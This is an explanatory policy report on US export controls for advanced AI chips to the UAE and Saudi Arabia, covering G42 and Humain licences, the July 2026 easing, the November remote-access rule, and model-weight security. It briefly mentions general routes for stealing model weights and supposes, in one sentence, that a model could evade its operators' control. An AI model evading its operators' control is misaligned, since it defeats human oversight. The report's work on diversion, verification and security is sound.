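In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case decisions with a worldwide system, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them, including the UAE, could import. It also put controls on some model weights. Approved companies could have built data centres in specified places without further authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export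 Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Figures from Hawkins and colleagues imply that G42 could have bought the equivalent of roughly 250,000 to 375,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip at the time. That limit was well above what G42 received over the next year.

Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2023 licence requirement remained in force throughout, so chip exports to the Gulf still needed a licence even without the quotas.

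### The 2025 deal and the wait for chips

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi that May, and the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The best-known figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Hawkins and colleagues during the talks. They said the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The UAE had pledged in March to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure.

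The first licences under the deal came in the autumn and were only for American customers such as Oracle. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Starting with American operators made sense if the main fear was diversion, because US authorities can question and punish them more easily than they can a company chaired by another country's national security adviser.

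G42 replied that its security was already "gold-standard". Semafor pointed out that this weakened its bargaining position, since a company that already meets the industry's standards has few improvements left to offer. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst, suggested that limited "bandwidth" in the administration might be causing the delay. She thought Saudi deals were stalling even more.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance.

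These numbers were small compared with the companies' plans. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity needs about 500,000 such chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 megawatts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) puts the figure at 100 megawatts. Either figure is at most a tenth of the gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE.

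Delivery was also slow. Humain had received at least some chips by December, but only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 before July 2026. Just Security blames the delay on arguments within the US administration and continuing concern about the UAE's relations with China. The Commerce Department had also reportedly pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises before the department authorised any sales.

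Sheikh Tahnoon's private dealings have added to the controversy. Just Security reports that before the November approvals, he bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing makes the official reasons for the approvals harder to take at face value. It does not prove that the purchase influenced the decision, however, and the long wait that followed the purchase counts against a simple exchange.

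### What changed in July 2026?

The Commerce Department considered making its approach to the Gulf a general rule. Under a draft it withdrew in March 2026, very large data centre projects would probably have needed security assurances between governments, and their operators would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

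Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the UAE special treatment on 10 July, moving it from the missile group to A:5, a group made up mostly of close US allies. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave two main reasons: the military partnership, including Emirati support for the American campaign against Iran, and the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of US technology.

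Countries in A:5 normally need no licence for AI chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted the approved recipients listed in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
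| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | No | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

Just Security concluded that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasised that only approved entities had gained easier access to AI chips. The two accounts are compatible because the rule frees G42 from licensing but does much less for other buyers, such as a private Emirati bank that wants its own computing cluster.

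The list does not include Anthropic, although MGX owns part of the company. It is also unclear whether the list covers the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to a government council but may not count as a government agency. Companies that apply to join the list can expect a decision within 30 days from the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The criteria include the company's record of compliance.

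The expiry date gives Washington more influence over G42 than a one-off approval would. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply again to stay on the list. The rule does not define a US company, but Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The reported talks about selling a majority stake would fit that promise.

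Selling a majority of G42 would be a much larger concession than any of the security measures. Abu Dhabi would give up formal control of its leading AI company, although it could keep a large stake and some influence. In return, it would get a more secure supply of chips, and the US government would gain more oversight of the company.

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the promise to treat MGX favourably and called for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about the risks to national security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

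### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies in the UAE still needed a licence to receive the chips after the country gained its new status. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had confirmed that its licence requirement applied to any company with a headquarters or parent in China, wherever it operated. This would include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai.

Renting the chips was less tightly controlled. Just Security noted that the limits on Chinese access to Emirati data centres came from the licences. G42 no longer needed licences for new chips. BIS narrowed this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November.

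The seller now needs a licence if it knows that a chip will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. Computing power counts as significant at an aggregate processing performance of 12 million on the scale BIS uses to rate chips, or about 750 H100s. The rule also applies if the operator changes its customers after delivery. Data centres already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

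BIS counts linked data centres together. If planners split the Abu Dhabi campus into a network of smaller sites, as Reuters reported they might, G42 could not avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them.

G42's exemption does not appear to help it here either. Under the July rule, approved recipients must still comply with the part of the regulations on forbidden users and uses, which is where BIS placed the new control. It is less certain which rental arrangements were legal before November, because Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about them as contestable.

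Data centres must also find out who owns or controls their customers, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A customer registered in Abu Dhabi could be owned by a Chinese company through several intermediate companies.

The US administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The term's use in the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) therefore does not mean that the rule is about systems more intelligent than people.

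### How much do outsiders know about the conditions?

The evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. In the table, "published" means that a government or company has stated the condition openly, "reported" means that journalists learned of it from others, often unnamed officials, and "inferred" means that only indirect evidence supports it.

| Condition | Who must meet it | Evidence |
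| --- | --- | --- |
| "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 and Humain, under the 2025 approvals | Published, without details |
| No significant computing power for Chinese companies without a licence | Data centres using controlled US chips | Published |
| Become a US company by 6 April 2027 or apply again | G42 and Core42 | Published |
| Matching investment in American AI infrastructure | The UAE | Published as a commitment |
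| One dollar invested in the US for each dollar spent at home | The UAE and Saudi Arabia | Reported |
| Four-fifths of the UAE's chips reserved for US companies | The UAE | Reported by unnamed people before the deal was final |
| Divestment from Huawei | G42 | Reported |
| Use of G42's Regulated Technology Environment | G42 | Published by G42 |
| Screening of staff and customers | G42 | A known practice; inferred as a licence condition |

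The last entry is based on a G42 spokesperson's remark to Semafor that the company built its security measures "to meet and exceed license conditions". This suggests that the licences required some of these measures, but it is unclear which ones. A ban on Chinese staff, for example, could be a US demand or G42's own attempt to make a good impression.

The Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department in January 2026 to publish its requirements. It argued, mainly on commercial grounds, that chipmakers and data centre operators could then invest with more certainty and that all approved partners would have to meet the same standards. The institute also wanted a fixed timetable for deliveries because chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear.

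Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the requirements were good. The department would have reason to keep some details secret, such as the layout of a site or the exact equipment that protects it. But publishing the general duties, including how often companies report, what they report and what happens if they break the rules, would give attackers little help.

### How does G42 try to prove where its chips are?

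G42 announced in November 2025 that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern its newly approved chips and had approval under Commerce Department guidelines, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, also promised to match in the United States whatever G42 built in the UAE.

Semafor traces G42's initial interest in secure data centres to the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that can force US technology companies to hand over customers' data in criminal investigations, even if they store it abroad. China had similar laws, and the UAE wanted to protect its data from foreign governments. G42 now presents its security measures as a way to reassure the US government.

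G42 has built its Emirati sites entirely with Western hardware to avoid hidden Chinese access. The computing equipment is physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so an attacker who hacks a camera should find it harder to reach the servers. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centres.

Its equipment also records activity inside in real time. A sharp change in computing use could suggest that a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. Monitoring computing use is a more useful check than nationality, which is a poor guide to whom someone works for.

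In February 2026, G42 proposed an expanded version of the system for Pax Silica members. It would continuously track where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system includes US government cybersecurity standards, and G42 offered it as a model for other countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

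Continuous tracking has a clear advantage over periodic audits, because an inspector who counts chips once a year does not know where they were between counts. One method gives each chip a secret key to sign regular messages, which makes the messages hard to fake from another machine. A trusted computer nearby can time the chip's replies, which will take longer if someone has moved the chip to another continent.

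It is unclear whether G42 uses these methods. Middle East AI News refers to "cryptographic token-level tracking", but a token can be a digital credential or one of the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Tracking credentials would help to identify the chip or user, while tracking pieces of text would record how much work a model was doing.

Location is the easiest of the three things to prove. Control is harder because a customer with the right papers may be acting for somebody else. Purpose is the hardest because measurements of computing use can show that a customer is probably training a large model, but not whether the model is for medical research or weapons design. To find out, G42 would need to know more about the customer's work, and customers with valuable models may not want to share those details.

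G42 also runs the data centres it proposes to monitor. American officials would have to trust its records or be able to inspect the equipment that produces them. Public accounts of the proposal do not make clear who would receive the records or whether anyone outside G42 could test them. If other countries copied the system, G42 would gain influence over rules it has to follow.

### What does Pax Silica add?

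Pax Silica is broader than the chip licences, covering energy, minerals, chip production and data centres. Its members aim to make these supply chains less dependent on unreliable or hostile countries. The UAE attended the first Pax Silica meeting in Washington in December 2025. Qatar joined on 12 January 2026 and the UAE two days later, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*.

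Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed, expected quicker US reviews of Emirati investments and valued the confirmation that the UAE was a trusted partner. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the project, argued that putting Israel and Qatar in the same group would also help them normalise relations sooner.

At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, Qatar, the UAE and Bahrain signed a statement on AI opportunities. The signatories supported "pro-innovation" regulation, wider access to computing power and joint research on energy and minerals. They also agreed to explore exporting complete AI systems together. Middle East AI News counted 35 signatories, including Bahrain, which had not formally joined Pax Silica.

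G42, Core42 and MGX, which wanted American chips, were part of the UAE's delegation, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). They were therefore present while their government discussed the conditions for a trusted supply chain.

A smaller group of ten countries, including Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, from software and manufacturing knowledge to ports and energy networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets from "undue access, influence or control", according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

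The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last group could eventually discuss how to protect model weights or test dangerous models, but the declaration mainly addresses supply disruptions and hostile access to technology.

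Gulf states that join risk offending China, with which they also trade. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Qatar and the UAE accepted that risk, although neither has publicly promised to end its other business in China.

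Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee easier access to chips. Four days after Singapore signed the declaration, a new US licence requirement for advanced chips going there took effect, because the commerce secretary saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. The UAE's exemption rests on its own agreement with Washington, and Qatar has no comparable exemption even though it joined Pax Silica before the UAE.

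### Where does this leave Saudi Arabia?

Saudi Arabia has received American chips without joining Pax Silica. In January 2026, Helberg said talks about its membership were in their "early stages", and it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration ten months later. The reason is not public. Israel's involvement may be an obstacle for Riyadh, although it did not stop Qatar from joining.

Humain still needs licences, which makes its expansion less predictable than G42's. In October 2026 it added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia plans, enough for about 42,000 GB300s at the Middle East Institute's rate of chips per megawatt. That is more than the entire November 2025 approval. The number depends on the type of chip, but Humain probably needs a further approval, even though most of the added capacity is for an American customer.

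Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. The kingdom can offer money, land and energy, but BIS also cited military cooperation and a record of controlling sensitive exports to justify the UAE's exemption. Washington might also want an American stake in Humain, as it seems to want in G42. Aramco's plan to take a significant minority stake would make that harder, though Humain's proposed New York listing could bring in American investors.

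## Do the chip conditions address frontier risk or only diversion to China?

The published conditions on American AI chips in the Gulf mostly address diversion, the risk that chips or access to them will reach a party the US government has not approved, such as a Chinese company. Some of the security measures against diversion also make model weights harder to steal. But no published condition requires a data centre or its customers to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to make sure people can control it.

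The 2025 licences for G42 and Humain have unpublished terms that could include safety requirements. But the US government has described the terms only as security and reporting requirements, and any safety terms would cover only the chips sold under those licences. G42 has been able to buy chips without a licence since July 2026.

### Which dangers do the conditions cover?

| Danger | Does a known condition prevent it? | Does a known condition detect it? |
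| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips shipped onward | Mostly: moving them needs US permission | Probably, through reports and inspections |
| Remote use by barred customers | Partly: large-scale use needs a licence, small-scale use does not | Sometimes: operators must check who owns their customers |
| Theft of model weights | Indirectly, through general security | Perhaps, if monitoring picks up an intruder |
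| An approved customer trains a dangerous model | Ignored, unless the supplier knows of a weapons purpose | Ignored, though monitoring may reveal a large training run |
| Loss of control | Ignored | Ignored |

The conditions deal best with the risk of chips being shipped onward. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor sensitive trade, according to the Federal Register notice on the UAE's new status.

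Remote use was a larger gap until November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Operators now need a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but training one large model that way would be hard.

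Measures that G42 adopted for other reasons give model weights some protection. Semafor reported that G42's computing equipment uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard. According to Middle East AI News, G42's compliance system also follows NIST SP 800-53, a general US catalogue of security controls for computer systems. Following those controls makes a site harder to break into. But no known chip condition specifies how well a data centre must protect the weights of an especially dangerous model.

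BIS does consider catastrophic misuse. In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS warned that advanced models could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction" and support cyberattacks. Johnson likewise connected the chip restrictions to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. The rule addresses these dangers by restricting companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, but it does nothing about approved companies that create the same dangers.

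One exemption in the rule does depend on what the customer is computing. Chinese companies may still use American chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see online, because BIS considers these less threatening. If BIS can exempt a use on those grounds, it could presumably also set conditions on dangerous uses.

### What if an approved customer trains a dangerous model?

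A Gulf data centre could have every chip in its place, an operator that reports accurately to Washington, and only approved companies with no Chinese owners as customers. One of those customers could still train a large model on biology papers and genetic data to help design medicines. The finished model might also be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the customer would not know because it had never tested for this.

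Nobody seems to have broken a known condition. The chips have not moved, no barred company has used them, and nobody has stolen the weights. The operator may have noticed the training run, because G42's monitoring can detect unusual changes in computing use. But if the operator asked, the customer would truthfully answer that it was working on medicines.

The rules on forbidden uses come closest to covering this case. US export regulations restrict the supply of goods to anyone the supplier knows will use them to make biological weapons, and approved recipients in the UAE are not exempt. But the rule would have applied only if the supplier had known that the customer was planning such a weapon, and here the danger is what other people could later do with the model.

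The customer could even publish the weights without clearly breaking a chip condition. The conditions govern the hardware, and the United States no longer has a specific licence requirement for advanced model weights.

Other laws might help. The EU's AI Act would require the developer of a sufficiently large general-purpose model to assess severe risks before offering it in Europe. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and can fine them for breaking their own rules. But a customer that is based outside both places and doesn't sell its model in either could avoid these laws. G42's voluntary thresholds might not apply either, because the model belongs to the customer.

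A short condition could close this gap. The operator could require any customer who trains a model above a certain size to have outsiders test it for severe risks before release. Finding competent testers would be harder, since no Gulf state has a known public body that does this work.

### How large a model could the approved chips train?

In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips or their equivalent, which is enough to train a very large model.

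One GB300 processor can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Large training runs reach perhaps 40% of the maximum speed, because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so all 35,000 processors working together would perform:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

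EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. The approved chips could train a model using 27 times the EU threshold and almost three times California's.

The Commerce Department may have been counting modules rather than processors, since Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two of these processors with a conventional one. If so, each company could buy 70,000 processors and the result would double.

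The department more likely meant single processors. It wrote "chips", and the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt works out to 2 kilowatts each, which is about right for one processor and its share of the supporting equipment.

| Computing power | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ (EU) | Time to reach 10²⁶ (California) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35,000 GB300 processors | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 33 days |
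| 70,000, if the approval counts pairs | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | Under 2 days | 17 days |
| A quarter of the 35,000 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 13 days | Over 4 months |
| 750 H100s, roughly the limit for Chinese customers without a licence | 2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months | Over 10 years |

The last row uses the same 40% and assumes about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100. On these figures, the November rule limits training by Chinese customers, as BIS intended. They can rent enough computing power to run a business or train a modest model, but would need more than a year to reach even the European threshold. An approved customer in the same building has no known limit of this kind.

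These are upper estimates for one company's 2025 approval, since neither G42 nor Humain is likely to use all its chips for one training run. But G42 is no longer limited to 35,000 chips, because it can now buy more without a licence.

The number of operations used to train a model is also a poor measure of its danger. Most models above 10²⁶ operations would be of no special use to someone making a weapon, but a much smaller model trained specially on biology might be. A customer could also add dangerous knowledge to an open model for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. MBZUAI used the same approach for a harmless purpose when it created K2-Think by improving a Chinese open model's reasoning. A threshold can help regulators decide which large models to test first, but they would need other ways to find dangerous small ones.

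### What did the January 2025 rule say about model weights?

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, best known for its limits on chips, also required licences to export some model weights. It was the closest the United States came, in the period of chip controls, to restricting exports of AI models themselves.

The licence requirement covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover weights that anyone could download. BIS also planned to leave out closed models weaker than the best open ones, because people could already get those better models for free.

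A Gulf company that wanted a copy of a leading American model's weights would therefore have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. The rule also covered some weights that companies trained abroad with American technology, so training a model in Abu Dhabi would not necessarily have avoided it. American companies could more easily use their own models in approved countries.

BIS wanted the rule to give those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations" access to the most advanced American models and the computing clusters needed to train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Data centre operators seeking general approval had to meet standards for cybersecurity, buildings and staff, and to report on their chips.

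Despite the word "safety", these standards were mainly for keeping technology from unauthorized users. An operator could have met all of them while its customer trained a model that could help make a biological weapon.

The rule would still have made some difference in the medicine company example. If the company's model was closed and large enough, it would have needed permission to send the weights to many foreign buyers, and an American official could then have asked what the model could do. The requirement would not have applied if the company had published the weights.

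None of this took effect in practice, because BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply with most of it. In November 2026, BIS formally deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. It warned about weapons of mass destruction in the same document.

The Gulf therefore lost a protection that was planned but not yet in operation. The Biden rule had treated the weights of advanced models as sensitive goods, like the chips, and made secure storage a condition of access. The Trump administration has not published a replacement for either part.

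There were reasonable objections to the old approach. A training threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to build better models with less computing power, and a licence requirement does not stop someone from stealing model weights. But the risk of theft is a reason to require stronger security at data centres, which the government could still do without licensing every transfer of weights.

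### What is the debate in Washington?

The Trump administration has treated Gulf chip sales mainly as a matter of trade, alliances and diversion. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser in 2025, argued that diversion from large data centres was easy to detect. The chips sit in server racks that weigh about two tons, so an inspector can check whether they are still there.

Public accounts of the US–UAE agreement also emphasise security. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that both governments would have to commit to protecting the technology. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reported that American officials promised continued access to chips with "demonstrable security compliance" at the first meeting of the two countries' working group. The two sides discussed export controls, investment screening and the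 protection of technology.

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) comes closest to a safety promise. It mentions "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" alongside American security standards, but does not explain what those efforts are. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the country's commitments as a reason for American regulators to be confident about how companies use the technology in the UAE. That confidence could extend to dangerous models, but the known commitments do not cover them.

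Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the easing of July 2026 also created revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

Sacks's argument is fairly strong for a guarded campus with thousands of heavy racks, but it does not apply to remote use, which does not require moving any racks. BIS later considered remote use serious enough for a new rule.

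Smuggling is also far from solved worldwide. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 13 times the number the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on the schemes that investigators have found, and it is not evidence that chips have leaked from Gulf data centres.

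The United States also does not treat every chip sale to China as unacceptable. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of these exports to case-by-case review. Washington aims to control what China gets, which is different from preventing anyone from building a dangerous model.

Critics in Congress have focused on tightening the controls. The best-known current bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted.

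Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

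The bill may become law as part of the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators were considering three chip-security bills for inclusion and expected to finish the text in December.

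Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The commerce secretary would have to require a security mechanism for exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law. The about four options would include periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", which does not guarantee that they will be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment off-site before inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes come with little warning.

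Even a perfect version of the bill would not help in the example of the medicine company, because its chips never left the building. In 2024, researchers at RAND looked beyond chip location, describing 38 ways to attack model weights and proposing five levels of security against them. The common standards that the Middle East Institute wants for Gulf data centres could also improve weight security, but they do not include tests of what models can do.

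The main disagreement about safety terms is whether the United States should use its control of chips to demand them. The case for doing so is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no known rules requiring tests for severe risks, and they want the chips badly enough to accept conditions they have not imposed themselves. The case against is that US federal law does not require such tests either, so Abu Dhabi could fairly ask why a model trained there should face stricter rules than one trained in Texas. Strict terms might also push some buyers towards Chinese chips.

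That objection is weaker for the security of model weights. If someone steals a dangerous model in the Gulf, the harm will not be confined to the region. American developers whose models run in Gulf data centres also have a commercial interest in preventing theft.

### Could diversion controls help to enforce a safety agreement?

The best argument for diversion controls as a safety measure is that they could later help governments enforce limits on training. Suppose several countries agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations unless outsiders had first tested smaller versions. To enforce this, they would need to know where large collections of chips were and how customers were using them, and chip controls are already creating ways to find out.

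Checking location is the most advanced part. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check, including GPS and video inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only two were good enough: physical inspections and a method that times signals between a chip and trusted servers. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. He still recommended inspections as a supplement because the timing method has serious limitations.

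The timing method depends on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could travel farther and back in that time. Beijing is about 6,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast proves roughly where the chip is, provided nobody has copied its secret key, but not what it is computing.

The November rule goes further by requiring data centre operators to identify their customers and add up the computing power they provide to Chinese ones. An operator that can do this could make the same calculation for every customer. The exemption for recommender systems also gives operators a reason to learn what some customers use the chips for. G42's monitoring could add a record of when and how heavily customers use the chips.

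This would give a government that wanted to limit training a useful start, because it would already know where the chips were and operators would be used to reporting to an outside authority. The Gulf could be a good place for a trial because a few companies run most of the large data centres there and have already accepted unusual monitoring.

But an agreement would need more than diversion controls provide. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, since a chatbot with millions of users can use as many chips as a training run. They would also have to link the parts of a training run that a developer had paused and resumed, or divided between countries. Chips could save occasional snapshots of the model during training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Developers would worry about their secrets, so the snapshots would need strong protection.

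The system would also need to cover chips outside American control. Smuggled chips might never respond to a location check, and China makes its own AI chips.

Trust is a bigger problem. Current controls give the United States information about its customers, and their main purpose is to keep China from getting American computing power. China would be unlikely to accept a safety agreement on those terms. It would want to verify American data centres too, using equipment that neither government could secretly alter. Engineers might be able to reuse some of the technology, but the two governments would have to negotiate the rest from the beginning.

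Finally, an agreement on training limits would need tests of the models themselves. Verified records could prove that a developer had stayed below 10²⁷ operations, but a model below that limit might still evade its operators' control or help someone make a weapon.

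## Does frontier AI in the Gulf create dangers of its own?

War is the best-documented danger. Iranian drones and missiles damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026, and the UAE is reportedly redesigning its largest AI project as a result. Security researchers have reasons to think that model weights are harder to protect in the Gulf than in the United States, but nobody seems to have measured the difference. AI could also make surveillance cheaper for governments that have already spied on their critics. Gulf funds own small stakes in several frontier developers, and it is unclear whether any fund has asked for safety terms.

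### Are model weights harder to protect in the Gulf?

Stealing model weights is difficult anywhere because the files are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, notes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, far too much to memorise. A thief with access can send the files out over the main network, over the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, or through a hidden channel. Strict limits on the speed of outgoing traffic give security staff time to notice the theft. Sending one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second.

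RAND's five-level scale, designed by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the usual measure of a site's defences. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* explained that level 1 stops amateurs and level 3 deals with criminal gangs or disloyal staff. According to the May 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a level 5 site should plausibly withstand the world's most capable states even when the site is their top priority.

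RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 design for data centres that run trained models. The design strictly separates the parts of the computer system and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Such a site has to be purpose-built, which could favour the Gulf because most of its planned capacity has not been built yet. It is unclear which level any Gulf site reaches today.

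The case that location matters is based more on argument than on measurement. Shah and Feldman argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that tampering with equipment is much easier overseas, where American oversight is weaker. They worry most about shared data centres, where a contractor who services one company's servers could plant a device next to another's. Their argument is about data centres worldwide, and G42's screening of staff and visitors should make planting a device harder in Abu Dhabi.

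Screening does not help if the host government itself wants the weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host countries may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The concern is greater in the UAE because G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025) raised the possibility that Gulf states would try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. There is no public sign that any of them has tried.

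The US eased its export rules in July 2026, which may have made theft harder to prevent. Just Security argued that the change left Washington with less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf.

A developer that runs its model in the Gulf will normally keep copies of the weights at home too, so the Gulf site gives thieves one more place to try. That holds even if the site is well guarded. A guarded data hall in Abu Dhabi may well be safer than some places where weights are kept in the United States, since developers sometimes still keep them on researchers' laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*.

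US officials addressed the concern about theft when they presented the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said the deals came with "rigorous security guarantees" against diversion and unauthorised access (The National, 2025). Two months later, CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) described the security measures as still under development. It supported building secure data centres in the Gulf, but recommended that frontier models continue to be trained in the United States and its closest allies.

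Outsiders cannot judge Krishnan's guarantees while the detailed terms are secret. Brookings has begun a nine-month project, with funding from Google's charitable arm, to assess how likely and serious each threat is. Its starting position is that none of the threats necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable, and that whether it is acceptable will depend on who operates a site and what runs there.

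### What did the Iranian attacks do to data centres?

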